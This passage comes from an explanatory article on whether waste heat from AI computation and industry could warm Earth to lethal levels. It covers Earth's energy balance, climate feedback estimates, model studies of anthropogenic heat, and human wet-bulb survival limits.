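# Lethal warming of Earth by waste heat from AI computation and industry

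## How Earth sheds heat and what waste heat adds

Nearly all the energy that machines, industry and computers use eventually becomes waste heat in the surrounding air, water and ground. Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it to space, and it radiates faster only when it is hotter. A civilization that releases more heat therefore warms the planet slightly, even if it burns no fossil fuel.

Waste heat directly warms Earth only a tiny amount today. Some writers on AI risk nevertheless argue that an economy run by AI systems could grow until its heat killed everyone, even if none of those systems meant harm. Any assessment of that claim has to start by comparing the power Earth takes in from the Sun with the power people add.

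### Earth's energy balance

At Earth's distance from the Sun, a square metre facing the light receives 1,361 watts. Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight with an area of πR², where R is Earth's radius, but its surface area is 4πR². Averaged over the whole surface, day and night, the sunlight is therefore a quarter of 1,361, or about 340 watts per square metre.

Clouds, air, ice and bright ground reflect roughly 30 percent of this straight back to space. Climate scientists call that fraction the albedo, or reflectivity, and write it A. What Earth absorbs is then

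1,361 ÷ 4 × (1 − 0.3) ≈ 238 watts per square metre,

which most people round to 240. Over the planet's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres it amounts to about 122,000 terawatts (a terawatt, or TW, is a trillion watts). Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, a study of what ever-growing energy use would do to planets like Earth, start from practically the same numbers.

Space is a vacuum, so Earth can lose heat to it only by radiation, which at Earth's temperature is infrared. Under the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square metre of an ideal radiator emits σT⁴ watts, where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Setting σT⁴ equal to 240 watts gives 255 kelvins, or −18 °C. The ground is much warmer, about 15 °C on average, because water vapour, carbon dioxide and other gases absorb infrared from below and send part of it back down.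 Most of the infrared that escapes to space comes from colder air several kilometres up.

Earth is in energy balance when it radiates as much power as it absorbs and generates. If something adds heat, Earth at first radiates less than it receives, so it warms. A warmer planet radiates more, so the balance tends to return at a higher temperature. Earth currently radiates about 1 watt per square metre less than it absorbs, because greenhouse gases have built up faster than the oceans can warm. It is harder to determine how much a given amount of extra heat would raise the temperature, because water vapour, clouds and ice also respond.

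Air conditioners, cooling towers and rivers that cool power stations move heat from one part of the planet to another, but the heat still has to leave Earth as infrared radiation.

### Human power beside sunlight

The world's energy supply in 2025 was 655 exajoules, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, and a year has about 31.6 million seconds, so this is an average of 20.8 TW, or about 2,500 watts per person. Other counts are slightly lower. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses 633 exajoules, or 20 TW, and the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) gives just over 600, or about 19 TW. A figure of 20 TW is precise enough for this section.

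Humans release about 20 TW of heat, which is 0.04 watts per square metre when spread over the whole planet. Researchers call human heat release per unit of area the anthropogenic heat flux. Absorbed sunlight is about six thousand times larger. Computers account for very little of the human share so far. Nachtrieb and Smith put AI at 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, or about 0.05 TW, and that figure appears to cover data centres of every kind.

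Waste heat is more fairly compared with the greenhouse effect that people have added than with sunlight. Climate scientists measure that added effect in watts per square metre of radiative forcing, a change in Earth's energy budget that tends to warm or cool the planet. Balbi and Lingam compare 0.04 watts per square metre of waste heat with 2.7 for greenhouse gases. More recent figures are higher, with the net forcing from all human influences since 1750 reaching about 3.1 watts per square metre by 2025. Carbon dioxide alone contributed 2.4, nearly sixty times the heat from all human energy use.

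The gap is so wide because waste heat escapes to space while carbon dioxide builds up in the air. A lump of coal gives off its heat as it burns, and Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, describes that heat as a single pulse that then dissipates. The carbon dioxide traps infrared every day it stays in the air, and some of it stays for thousands of years. A power station that burns coal steadily releases the same heat each day, but its carbon dioxide accumulates, so the warming from the gas must eventually overtake the warming from the fire.

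That point comes after 34 days for coal, 45 for oil and 59 for natural gas, according to a 2015 calculation by Zhang and Caldeira that Firth, Zhang and Yang cite in *Quantification of Global Waste Heat and Its Environmental Effects*. The exact figures deserve some caution, because Firth and colleagues found that carbon dioxide exerts 13 times the forcing of waste heat for all emissions between 2014 and 2030. A crossover within weeks should produce a ratio several times higher over those sixteen years. Neither the ordering nor the reason for it is in doubt.

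Unlike carbon dioxide, which keeps warming the planet long after it is emitted, waste heat is added only while machines are running. Once they stop, Earth radiates away the heat it has stored. Machines would therefore have to keep running at enormous power to hold Earth at a deadly temperature by waste heat alone.

### Which energy sources add heat

Only some of the energy people use adds heat to the planet. Nachtrieb and Smith call this "new" heat, meaning energy that was not already part of the flow from the Sun through Earth and back out to space.

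Burning fossil fuel adds heat because it quickly releases energy from sunlight that plants stored over millions of years. Nuclear fission and fusion add heat too, by freeing energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. Power stations that boil water add much more heat than they deliver as electricity. In the IEA's accounts, nuclear reactors supplied 31 exajoules of energy in 2025 and generated 2,858 terawatt-hours of electricity, or about 10 exajoules. About two thirds of the energy went into the surroundings at the power station, and the remaining third became heat later, in homes and factories.

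Solar power beamed from space adds heat to Earth, even though it is solar. The satellite collects sunlight that would have missed Earth and sends it down as microwaves, so all the power that reaches the ground is extra heat. Balbi and Lingam therefore count it among the sources that add heat. Its one advantage over a reactor is that the losses at the satellite's end stay in space.

Wind and hydropower add essentially no heat. Sunlight drives the winds and lifts the water that fills reservoirs. Without a turbine, the wind would have lost its energy to friction and the falling water would have slightly warmed the riverbed. A turbine changes where and when that heat is released. Burning firewood is much the same, because the wood would have released its energy anyway as it rotted.

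Coal, oil, gas and nuclear power account for 553 exajoules a year in the IEA's table, or about 17.5 TW. So the heat people add today is closer to 0.034 watts per square metre than to 0.04.

Solar panels need a small calculation. Most of the sunlight that lands on a panel would have heated the ground underneath it anyway, so the panel adds heat only to the extent that it reflects less than the ground did. Let A be the reflectivity of what the panel covers and A_s the reflectivity of the panel itself. When an amount of sunlight I arrives, the panel absorbs I × (1 − A_s). The bare ground would have absorbed I × (1 − A). The difference is I × (A − A_s), and writing it in terms of what the panel absorbs gives the formula that Balbi and Lingam use, with the reflectivity of the whole planet for A:

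added heat = power collected × (A − A_s) / (1 − A_s).

"Power collected" here means all the sunlight the panel absorbs, including the part it doesn't turn into electricity. Counting only the electricity makes panels look several times less harmful than they are.

Suppose 1,000 watts of sunlight fall on a panel that reflects 10 percent, and the surface below would have reflected 30 percent. The panel absorbs 900 watts, and the formula gives 900 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 200 watts of added heat. If the panel is 20 percent efficient, it also produces 200 watts of electricity. In this example, each watt of solar electricity adds one watt of new heat, compared with three for a nuclear plant. The electricity is not counted separately because those 200 watts are already part of the 900 and turn into heat wherever someone uses them.

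The heat the same panel adds depends on how much sunlight the ground beneath it reflects. It adds 300 watts over pale desert that reflects 40 percent, but only 50 watts over forest that reflects 15 percent. Over ground darker than the panel, it would cool the planet slightly. Using the planet's average reflectivity of 30 percent probably overstates the effect in most places, because clouds do much of Earth's reflecting and a panel on the ground cannot absorb light that clouds have already reflected.

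Nachtrieb and Smith set the upper limit for solar panels on Earth at all the sunlight that strikes the planet, about 5.5 million exajoules a year or 173,000 TW, ignoring the physical limits on solar cells. The physicist Tom Murphy made a more realistic estimate on the blog *Do the Math*. He started from the 70 percent of sunlight that Earth does not reflect, counted only the 28 percent of the globe that is land, and assumed panels with an efficiency of 20 percent. The result is about 7,000 TW, some 340 times what people use now, and it would require covering every field, forest and city with panels. Actual solar output in 2025 was nearly 2,700 terawatt-hours, an average of 0.3 TW.

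Covering the continents with solar panels, as in Murphy's scenario, would add up to 7,000 TW of heat at one watt of heat per watt of electricity, and probably less because much of the land is already fairly dark. Estimates of lethal waste heat begin at about that level, so ground-based solar power could barely reach the lethal range even if it used all the land. An economy using tens of thousands of terawatts would have to get most of that power from fusion or from space, and every watt from those sources would add a full watt of heat.

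### Why useful work ends as heat too

The term "waste heat" can be confusing because engineers usually use "waste" to mean only the energy that a process fails to use. Firth and colleagues define waste heat as the thermal energy in exhaust gases and liquid effluents, and they expect it to account for about half of the world's energy use in 2030. The foreword to the Energy Institute's review gives a broader estimate, that two thirds of global energy supply is lost as heat. Both figures exclude the energy that did something useful, which also becomes heat.

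Energy that does useful work becomes heat a little later. A car's engine loses most of the fuel's energy through the radiator and the exhaust pipe. The rest moves the car, and air resistance, tyres and brakes turn all of that motion into heat by the time the car is parked. A lamp's light warms the walls that absorb it. In a computer, the currents that switch the transistors heat the chips, and the answer to a calculation carries away practically no energy, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts is in effect a 100-megawatt heater. Energy does not disappear, and friction, electrical resistance and absorption keep converting its orderly forms into the random motion of molecules, which on average does not turn back into those forms by itself.

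Better efficiency helps only by reducing the energy needed for a given job. The energy people do use still becomes heat, so an economy that uses 20 TW releases the same amount of heat whether it is efficient or wasteful.

A small share of the energy people use is stored in products instead of becoming heat right away. *Waste heat an overview*, from the Indian research institute CSTEP, allows for this by defining waste heat as all the primary energy that people expend and do not store. Plastics are the biggest example. The world makes roughly 400 million tonnes of them a year, at about 40 megajoules per kilogram, so a year's output stores about 16 exajoules, or 2 to 3 percent of annual energy supply, until the plastics burn or decay. Smelted metals, charged batteries and the raised weight of buildings store less.

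The other exception is energy that leaves Earth directly, such as radio signals and city light that shines upward through clear air. The amount is negligible today and would be hard to make large, because heat close to the temperature of its surroundings is nearly useless for powering a transmitter.

### Where the idea came from

Concern about waste heat is older than most of the concern about carbon dioxide. In the early 1960s the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated that if energy use kept growing at the rate of the time, heat from human activity would rival the energy arriving from the Sun in under two hundred years. Balbi and Lingam quote his 1969 restatement. Around the same period, the physicist J. H. Fremlin treated heat as the last limit on population. According to Time magazine's report of his work, 60 million billion people, packed 120 to the square metre in air-conditioned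 buildings of 2,000 storeys, would keep Earth's outer skin glowing orange-red.

Amory Lovins brought the argument into energy policy with *Thermal Limits to World Energy Use* (1973). In a paper first circulated in 1970, he warned that heat from growing energy use might seriously disturb the climate in less than a century, and concluded that it was imprudent to adopt nuclear power as the best energy source for protecting the climate.

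Later writers keep returning to a calculation in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, by the astronomer von Hoerner (1975). Von Hoerner examined whether growing civilizations could escape their limits by settling other planets, and listed energy as one of the limits at home. The paper judged that Earth could not warm by more than about 1 °C without severe changes to sea level, cloudiness and rainfall. One degree is 0.3 percent of 300 kelvins. Radiated power is proportional to the fourth power of temperature, so Earth would radiate about 1.2 percent more power after this rise, and 1.2 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth is 2,100 TW. That was 317 times the 6.6 TW that the world then used. If world energy use grew by 7 percent a year, as Western consumption did in those years, it would reach that level in 82 years.

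Von Hoerner based his limit on 1.2 percent of all incoming sunlight, but Earth radiates only what it absorbs, and correcting for that lowers the limit to about 1,500 TW. His assumed growth rate of 7 percent a year was also much too high. World energy use has risen by about 2 percent a year since 1972, so it has tripled, whereas 7 percent growth would have multiplied it by more than thirty. His threshold of 1 °C of warming marks disruption, and people already live in a world that much warmer. Heat that kills them in large numbers would take far more power.

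After that, the idea was discussed mostly by people who think about extraterrestrial life, because it helps them estimate how long a technological civilization might last. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) updates von Hoerner's estimates with four more decades of data, and Balbi and Lingam continue this line of work. Nachtrieb and Smith argue that AI could raise the annual growth of electricity demand from 3 percent to 15 percent, twice the rate von Hoerner assumed.

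## How much warming a given amount of waste heat causes

Von Hoerner used only the Stefan–Boltzmann law to calculate that 2,100 TW of waste heat would warm Earth by 1 °C. The same law yields a formula for the warming from any amount of waste heat. The formula takes a few lines to derive and people still use it, but it gives only about a third of the warming that modern climate science supports.

### The fourth-root formula

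Let Q be the waste heat in watts per square metre, averaged over the whole planet and counting only heat that is new to Earth. To be in energy balance, Earth then has to radiate 240 + Q. Ground at the average temperature of 288 kelvins (15 °C) emits about 390 watts per square metre, but because of the greenhouse effect only 240 leave for space. The ratio of the two, 240 ÷ 390 or about 0.62, measures how easily heat escapes. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam call it τ and write the balance in this form:

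240 + Q = τσT⁴

Without waste heat, the temperature is T₀ = 288 kelvins and the balance is 240 = τσT₀⁴. Dividing the first equation by the second removes both τ and σ:

(T / T₀)⁴ = 1 + Q/240

The warming ΔT is T − T₀, so taking the fourth root gives

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/240)^(1/4) − 1].

Suppose waste heat reached 1 percent of absorbed sunlight. That is 2.4 watts per square metre, or about 1,200 TW, 60 times what people release today. In this estimate, temperature scales with the fourth root of total heat input. The fourth root of 1.01 is about 1.0025, so Earth's average surface temperature of 288 K would rise by about a quarter of a percent, or 0.7 °C.

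For small amounts of heat, the formula gives roughly 0.3 °C of warming for each watt per square metre. One watt per square metre over the whole planet is 510 TW, so a degree of warming takes about 1,700 TW.

### Water vapour, clouds and ice

The derivation is weakest at the step where τ cancels. It cancels only if the warmer atmosphere lets out the same fraction of the ground's radiation as before and Earth still absorbs 240 watts per square metre of sunlight, but both change as Earth warms. Air can hold about 7 percent more water vapour for each degree of warming, and water vapour is a greenhouse gas. Melting snow and sea ice expose darker ground and water. Changes in low clouds over the subtropical oceans also add to the warming.

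The latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has a chapter on these responses. There Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, estimate how many watts per square metre each one is worth per degree of warming. If nothing changed except temperature, Earth would shed an extra 3.22 watts. Climate scientists call this the Planck response, and the fourth-root formula is nearly the same thing, since it works out at 3.33. Water vapour takes back 1.30 of those watts, after allowing for the way the upper air warms faster than the ground and so radiates more. Clouds take back 0.42, and the loss of snow and ice 0.35. Changes in vegetation and in gases other than carbon dioxide come to about 0.01 in the other direction. The sum is

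λ = 3.22 − 1.30 − 0.42 − 0.35 + 0.01 = 1.16 watts per square metre per degree.

This is the feedback parameter, the extra heat Earth sheds for each degree once the rest of the climate has responded. The planet stops warming when the extra heat it sheds equals the extra heat it receives, λ × ΔT = Q, so

ΔT = Q/λ.

By this formula, waste heat at 1 percent of absorbed sunlight causes 2.4 ÷ 1.16, or about 2 °C, of warming instead of 0.7 °C. One degree of warming takes about 600 TW instead of 1,700 TW. The 20 TW that people release today causes about 0.03 °C. Both formulas give the temperature rise after the oceans have finished warming.

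Balbi and Lingam advise treating their formula's results as underestimates, because the formula leaves out changes in the climate itself. They wanted rough dates for exponentially growing civilizations, and a threefold error in power shifts such dates by much less than a factor of three. But an estimate of how much power would be lethal would be off by the full factor of three.

The value of λ is uncertain, mostly because of clouds. Forster and colleagues put it very likely between 0.51 and 1.81, so a degree of warming could take from 260 to 920 TW. Combining all their evidence, they also estimate that doubling carbon dioxide exerts a forcing of 3.93 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by 3 °C. Dividing that forcing by the warming gives a slightly higher λ of 1.31, or about 670 TW per degree.

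Newer studies mostly suggest that each degree of warming takes less power. Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude of Earth's energy imbalance*, compared 30 climate models with satellite measurements for 2001 to 2025. The models that came closest to the observed imbalance warm by 3 to 5 °C when carbon dioxide doubles. With the IPCC's forcing, that range corresponds to a λ between 1.3 and 0.8, or 670 to 400 TW per degree. There is reason to doubt the models, since 22 of the 30 failed to reproduce how fast the imbalance has grown since 1985. But Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance*, found that the less sensitive models do badly on that test too.

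*Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits* (Cai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calculates a theoretical sensitivity from the average state of the atmosphere between 1980 and 2000, without running a climate model into the future. The result is 1.15 °C per watt per square metre, so λ would be 0.87 and only 440 TW would be needed to warm Earth by a degree. The paper also gets 3.02 °C for doubled carbon dioxide, which implies that the doubling exerts about 2.6 watts per square metre, far below the IPCC's 3.93. The gap probably arises because the paper counts the forcing before the atmosphere has had time to adjust, while the IPCC counts it afterwards. The 0.87 therefore cannot directly replace 1.16.

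So 600 TW per degree is still a fair central figure, and if it is wrong, it is probably too high. Warming from waste heat would also make oceans and soils release carbon dioxide, which would cause further warming. λ leaves this effect out because climate scientists treat carbon dioxide as a forcing. Over thousands of years, shrinking ice sheets would add more warming.

### Where the second formula stops working

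The table applies both formulas to four levels of waste heat. The range in the fourth column uses the values of λ that Forster and colleagues consider likely, 0.78 to 1.54.

| Waste heat | Watts per m² | Fourth-root formula | Q/λ, with likely range | Is λ still constant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TW (5 times today) | 0.2 | 0.06 °C | 0.17 °C (0.13–0.25) | Yes |
| 1,000 TW (50 times) | 2.0 | 0.6 °C | 1.7 °C (1.3–2.5) | Just about |
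| 5,000 TW (250 times) | 9.8 | 2.9 °C | 8.5 °C (6.4–12.6) | No, probably too low |
| 20,000 TW (1,000 times) | 39 | 11 °C | 34 °C | No, not a usable forecast |

The cut-off comes from the evidence behind λ. Forster and colleagues based their value on a climate between zero and about 3 °C warmer than before industrialization. People had warmed the planet by 1.3 °C by 2019, so adding 1,000 TW of waste heat would bring it to the edge of that range.

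λ most likely shrinks as the planet heats up. In most models, water vapour and clouds amplify warming more strongly at higher temperatures. Ice amplifies it less, because there is less left to melt, but not by enough to compensate. λ shrank in seven of ten recent models in one comparison, and in several hot periods of the distant past, though not in the moderately warm Pliocene. Forster and colleagues have high confidence that λ shrinks with warming, but they don't estimate by how much. As an illustration, if λ averaged 0.9 over the course of the warming, 5,000 TW would warm the planet by 11 °C, not 8.5 °C.

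The estimate in the last row is even less reliable, because adding 34 °C to today's average gives 49 °C, and the IPCC's evidence on how λ changes extends only to about 40 °C. Near those temperatures, Earth may not settle into any climate resembling the present one.

The choice of formula also explains most of the spread in estimates of lethal power. Balbi and Lingam cite heat-stress research according to which large areas become uninhabitable at about 12 °C of warming. That much warming takes a little over 20,000 TW by the fourth-root formula, but about 7,000 TW by Q/λ, which is based on much better physics.

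### Whether heat at the ground acts like carbon dioxide

Researchers worked out λ mainly for carbon dioxide, which warms the planet by holding back infrared throughout the atmosphere, while machines release their heat at or near the ground. Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues call waste heat a "thermal" forcing to mark this difference. Each watt adds the same amount to the planet's overall energy budget, but the temperature at the ground could still depend on where the heat enters.

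Cai and colleagues explain why by dividing the atmosphere into 36 layers, with the ground as a 37th, and following a dose of energy put into one of them. The layer warms and emits more infrared. Other layers absorb some of it, warm up, and return a fraction g of the original dose, while the rest escapes to space. The cycle then repeats with the returned energy. If g were 0.5, one watt put into the ground would lead to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 watts of extra emission there, and space would receive 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 watt. The total reaching space always equals the original dose, whichever layer received it, but the layer's total extra emission depends on g, which differs between layers.

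Measurements from above the atmosphere are therefore not enough to determine how much a layer has warmed. All of a watt released at the ground enters the exchange of heat between the ground and the air from the ground side, whereas part of carbon dioxide's forcing heats the air first. Balbi and Lingam similarly argue that treating waste heat as extra sunlight understates the warming.

On this reasoning, waste heat should warm the ground somewhat more than an equal forcing from carbon dioxide. The difference is probably modest, because the circuits describe exchanges of radiation, while in the real atmosphere rising air and evaporating water also move heat quickly from the ground to the air above, making their temperatures rise and fall together.

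The warming also depends on where the heat is released. In the tropics, rising air spreads warmth through a deep layer of atmosphere, which radiates it to space easily. Near the poles, the warmth stays close to the ground and escapes less easily, as Forster and colleagues explain. A watt released in the far north should therefore warm the planet more than one released at the equator. People release most of their heat in the northern mid-latitudes.

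A simple test is to compare model runs for the two kinds of forcing. Steiglechner, Martin and Feulner (2019, *Nuclear power to tackle climate change?*) added human heat to CLIMBER-3α, a model with a full ocean and a simplified atmosphere. They mapped the heat by region and let it grow by 2 percent a year. By 2100 it reached 0.201 watts per square metre and had warmed the planet by 0.086 °C. In a second run, with slower growth, it reached 0.117 watts per square metre and caused 0.055 °C of warming. The runs therefore give 0.43 and 0.47 °C of warming per watt per square metre.

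The comparable figure for carbon dioxide comes from the warming reached when its concentration has doubled after 70 years of steady increase, while the oceans are still warming in response. The IPCC's best estimate of that warming is 1.8 °C. Dividing it by the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, 3.93 W/m², gives 0.46 °C per W/m². This is very close to the waste-heat figure, but the agreement may be partly coincidence, because simplified atmospheric models of this sort usually lack a proper treatment of water vapour and clouds, and the warming in both runs is under a tenth of a degree. Still, the result gives no reason to use a different λ for waste heat.

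The runs also showed that the warming was strongest around the places that released the heat and in the Arctic, where hardly anyone lives. An earlier thesis, *Estimating global warming from anthropogenic heat emissions* (Steiglechner, 2018), found that letting ice melt in a simple model divided by latitude raised the warming well above that of a model with no geography. Across all the reasonable set-ups, today's waste heat warmed the planet by 0.010 to 0.016 °C, and the fourth-root formula gives the lower end of that range.

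### Waste heat in full climate models

Climate modellers have added heat from human activity to their models since at least 1972, the date of the oldest such experiment on the reading list of *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a page run by UCAR, an American atmospheric research consortium. The study that later authors cite most is *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (2009), in which Mark Flanner, then at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, put realistic maps of this heat into a model with a full atmosphere and let the climate settle.

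Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) laid out the method in a talk of the same title. They began with each country's energy use, leaving out sources such as wind and hydropower that add no heat. Within each country they spread the heat according to population, on a grid of squares about 5 kilometres across, reasoning that people use most energy close to where they live. They included rough daily and seasonal cycles, and put all the heat into the lowest layer of the model's air.

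Heating in the resulting maps varies widely by region. In 2005 the global average was 0.028 watts per square metre, but the continental United States averaged 0.39, western Europe 0.68, Japan 2.1 and the Netherlands 4.2. The western European figure was about 40 percent of the forcing from carbon dioxide over the same area. Flanner projected a global average of 0.06 watts per square metre in 2040 and 0.19 in 2100. The 2100 figure equals just under 100 TW, so the experiment belongs in the first row of the table above.

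The 2005 and 2040 heat produced no continent-wide warming that Flanner could distinguish from the model's natural variation. The 2100 heat produced a detectable warming of 0.4 to 0.9 °C. In individual grid squares where today's heat exceeds 3 watts per square metre, the air was already measurably warmer, and the layer of air that mixes with the ground was deeper.

The 0.4 to 0.9 °C is the warming over the continents, not the whole planet. The global average of 0.19 watts per square metre should produce only 0.16 °C by Q/λ, and the continents warmed more because they received several times the average heat. Balbi and Lingam come close to treating the continental figure as global when they cite Flanner, along with others, for a global rise of up to about 1 °C within the century.

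For the same reason, one check that Balbi and Lingam make on their formula is weaker than it looks. They put the 1.2 watts per square metre that Flanner projected for the United States and western Europe in 2100 into the fourth-root formula and get 0.36 °C. They call this good agreement with the 0.44 to 0.54 °C that Flanner's model gave for those regions. But the formula describes a whole planet, which can lose heat only to space. Wind also carries heat from a region to its neighbours, which keeps the region cooler, while feedbacks make it warmer. The formula omits both effects, and the omissions partly cancel. They would not cancel if the entire planet received 1.2 watts per square metre.

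In a later experiment, described in *Energy consumption and the unexplained winter warming over northern Asia and North America*, Zhang, Cai and Hu (2013) took the world's energy use in 2006, 15.8 TW, and added heat to a global model only at the 86 grid points where the heat released exceeds 0.4 watts per square metre. They put the heat into the lowest layer of air and ran the model five times, for a century each. Parts of North America and Eurasia warmed by as much as 1 °C in autumn and winter, some of them far from any large source of heat. Mark McCarthy, a climate scientist at Britain's Met Office, called the size of the result "quite surprising" in Science News' *Human-made waste heat warms climate*.

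Zhang and colleagues' results don't show that waste heat warms the planet far more than Q/λ implies. They attribute the effect they found to a shift in the winds, which moves existing warmth from one place to another. They also held sea temperatures fixed, so the oceans could not respond and the runs could not measure a global λ. Flanner mapped present-day waste heat over the whole world and found no continent-wide signal from it. If the shift is real, it concerns regional winters at today's power levels and can't be used to estimate the global temperature at a hundred times the power.

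### Checking some rough estimates

A year before Flanner's study, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson published an estimate in *Eos*, a magazine for earth scientists. According to Balbi and Lingam, he estimated that waste heat would warm Earth by about 10 °C in 350 years if energy use kept growing as it had.

Chaisson's numbers fit the fourth-root formula, by which 10 °C of warming takes about 18,000 TW. Energy use would reach that level in 350 years if it grew 2 percent a year from 2008. With feedbacks, 10 °C takes at most 6,000 TW, which energy use would reach some 55 years sooner at the same growth rate. Chaisson's estimate is therefore more open to doubt about growth than about climate. *limits to clean energy* (2008), a blog post about the article, points out that if everyone on Earth used energy at the American rate or well above it, the heat would be about a third of a watt per square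 metre. By Q/λ, that would cause 0.3 °C of warming. Reaching 10 °C would require growth to continue long after everyone is rich by present standards.

Economists still use the fourth-root formula. Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, built it into a model in which heat damages the economy, and found 1 to 2 °C of warming from waste heat by 2100. That is more than ten times what the formula should give. They put today's waste heat at 0.1 watts per square metre, over twice the usual figure, but even tripling that by 2100, as their baseline growth rate would, yields only 0.1 °C. A likely cause of the discrepancy is that their equation leaves out the greenhouse effect. Sunlight alone would give a temperature of 255 kelvins, and they chose the constant for waste heat so that the present temperature came out at 288. Their waste-heat term therefore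 appears to include the warming from the greenhouse effect, which the model then increases as the economy grows.

A calculation from an online discussion of the boiling-oceans scenario also leaves out the greenhouse effect, but its error is in the opposite direction. It raises human power use a thousandfold, from 19 to 19,000 TW, and gets a warming of 10 °C, from 254 to 264 kelvins. The arithmetic is correct for a planet with no greenhouse gases. Starting from the real 288 kelvins gives a similar warming of 11 °C, because the formula raises any starting temperature by the same percentage.

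Feedbacks make a much bigger difference. Dividing the same heat by λ gives 32 °C of warming, and the warming could be greater because λ probably shrinks as the planet warms. Warming would reach 10 °C at about 300 times today's power, or less. Carbon dioxide from warmer seas and methane from thawing permafrost, which are mentioned but not counted in the calculation, would raise the temperature further.

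Only one of its simplifications exaggerates the warming. It treats every watt as new heat, which overstates the effect of wind and ground-based solar power. But most of a 19,000 TW economy would have to run on other sources.

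## How much heat people can survive

*Waste Heat and Habitability* puts the loss of large habitable areas at 12 °C of global average warming. But heat kills people in particular places, on days when their bodies gain heat faster than they can lose it, and humidity matters as much as temperature. To find a lethal amount of power, it helps to start with the weather that kills people and work back to the warming that would produce it.

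### How a body loses heat

A resting adult produces about 100 watts of heat and must shed all of it. In cool air this is easy, because the skin warms the air next to it and radiates infrared to colder surroundings. In air hotter than the skin, both flows reverse and heat the body, leaving only sweat to cool it. Evaporating a gram of sweat removes about 2,400 joules, so a person resting in the shade has to evaporate roughly 150 grams an hour just to shed those 100 watts.

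Sweat evaporates more slowly in humid air. If the air is humid enough, sweat runs off the skin and barely cools the body. Scientists combine temperature and humidity in the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporating water can reach in given air. To measure it, they wrap a thermometer's bulb in wet cloth and blow air across the cloth. In saturated air the cloth doesn't cool, so the wet-bulb temperature equals the ordinary air temperature.

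*A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* (Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues, 2023) gives figures that show how far air temperature and wet-bulb temperature can differ. Desert air at 46 °C and 10 percent relative humidity has a wet-bulb temperature of only 22 °C, while air at 38 °C and 75 percent humidity has one of 34 °C. Sweat can still cool the skin in the desert air if the person sweats fast enough, but in the humid air no amount of sweat can bring the skin below 34 °C.

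### The 35 °C limit

Heat flows from the body's core to the skin only if the skin is cooler. The core stays near 37 °C, and the skin is normally at 35 °C or below. When the wet-bulb temperature is above 35 °C, neither sweat nor wind can cool the skin to 35 °C, so heat builds up in the body. A core temperature of 42 or 43 °C is lethal. *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010) used this reasoning to estimate how much global warming people could tolerate.

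People can store heat for a few hours if they can cool down afterwards, but they have little chance to do so in humid heatwaves, because the wet-bulb temperature usually falls by only 2 or 3 °C at night. Sherwood and Huber therefore put the survival limit close to a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C for a six-hour peak, and added that it "could be a degree or two off".

They then used six-hourly weather data from 1999 to 2008 to find each year's highest wet-bulb temperature at each place on land between 60° north and 60° south. These peaks were surprisingly similar, most commonly 26 to 27 °C and never above 31 °C. Deserts are hotter than the tropics but much drier, so their wet-bulb peaks are no higher. Summer heatwaves in China or the eastern United States are about as bad as tropical ones. The ceiling probably exists because hot, humid air eventually becomes buoyant enough to rise in storms,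 which cool the air near the ground.

A rise of 5 °C in these peaks would take the worst places past 35 °C, and a rise of 8.5 °C would bring the most common peak to 35 °C. To find how much global warming would cause these rises, Sherwood and Huber ran a climate model with various amounts of carbon dioxide. The peaks followed temperatures in the tropics, which warm less than the planet as a whole, so they rose by only 0.75 °C for each degree of global warming. Some regions would therefore pass 35 °C in a typical year after about 7 °C of global warming (5 ÷ 0.75). After 11 to 12 °C (8.5 ÷ 0.75), those regions would include the places where most people now live.

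Lethal heat would affect a larger share of people than of land, because people crowd into low, rainy places, where wet-bulb temperatures are highest. Sherwood and Huber wrote that 10 °C of warming would probably cut the habitable land area nearly in half. Their figures are for the worst hours of the year, so a place that passes the limit could still be tolerable for months at a time.

Later work suggests that some places would reach a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C with less warming. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* (2023) reports that models with full oceans reach this value around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia at 3 to 4 °C of global warming. *Mortality impacts of the most extreme heat events*, a 2025 review by Matthews, Raymond and colleagues, reports that weather stations in Jacobabad, Pakistan, and Ras al-Khaimah in the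 United Arab Emirates have already recorded such values briefly.

### Lower limits in the laboratory

Sherwood and Huber's limit is generous because it assumes a person who is naked, soaked with water and resting in the shade in a gale. *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) measured how heat affects lightly active people in ordinary clothes.

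The 24 volunteers, 11 men and 13 women aged 18 to 34, swallowed capsules that transmitted their core temperature. They then pedalled very gently in a climate chamber, at an effort meant to match everyday activities. After half an hour, the researchers began raising either the humidity or the air temperature every five minutes, until the volunteer's core temperature clearly began to climb. The researchers ran six versions of the test, each with eight or nine people.

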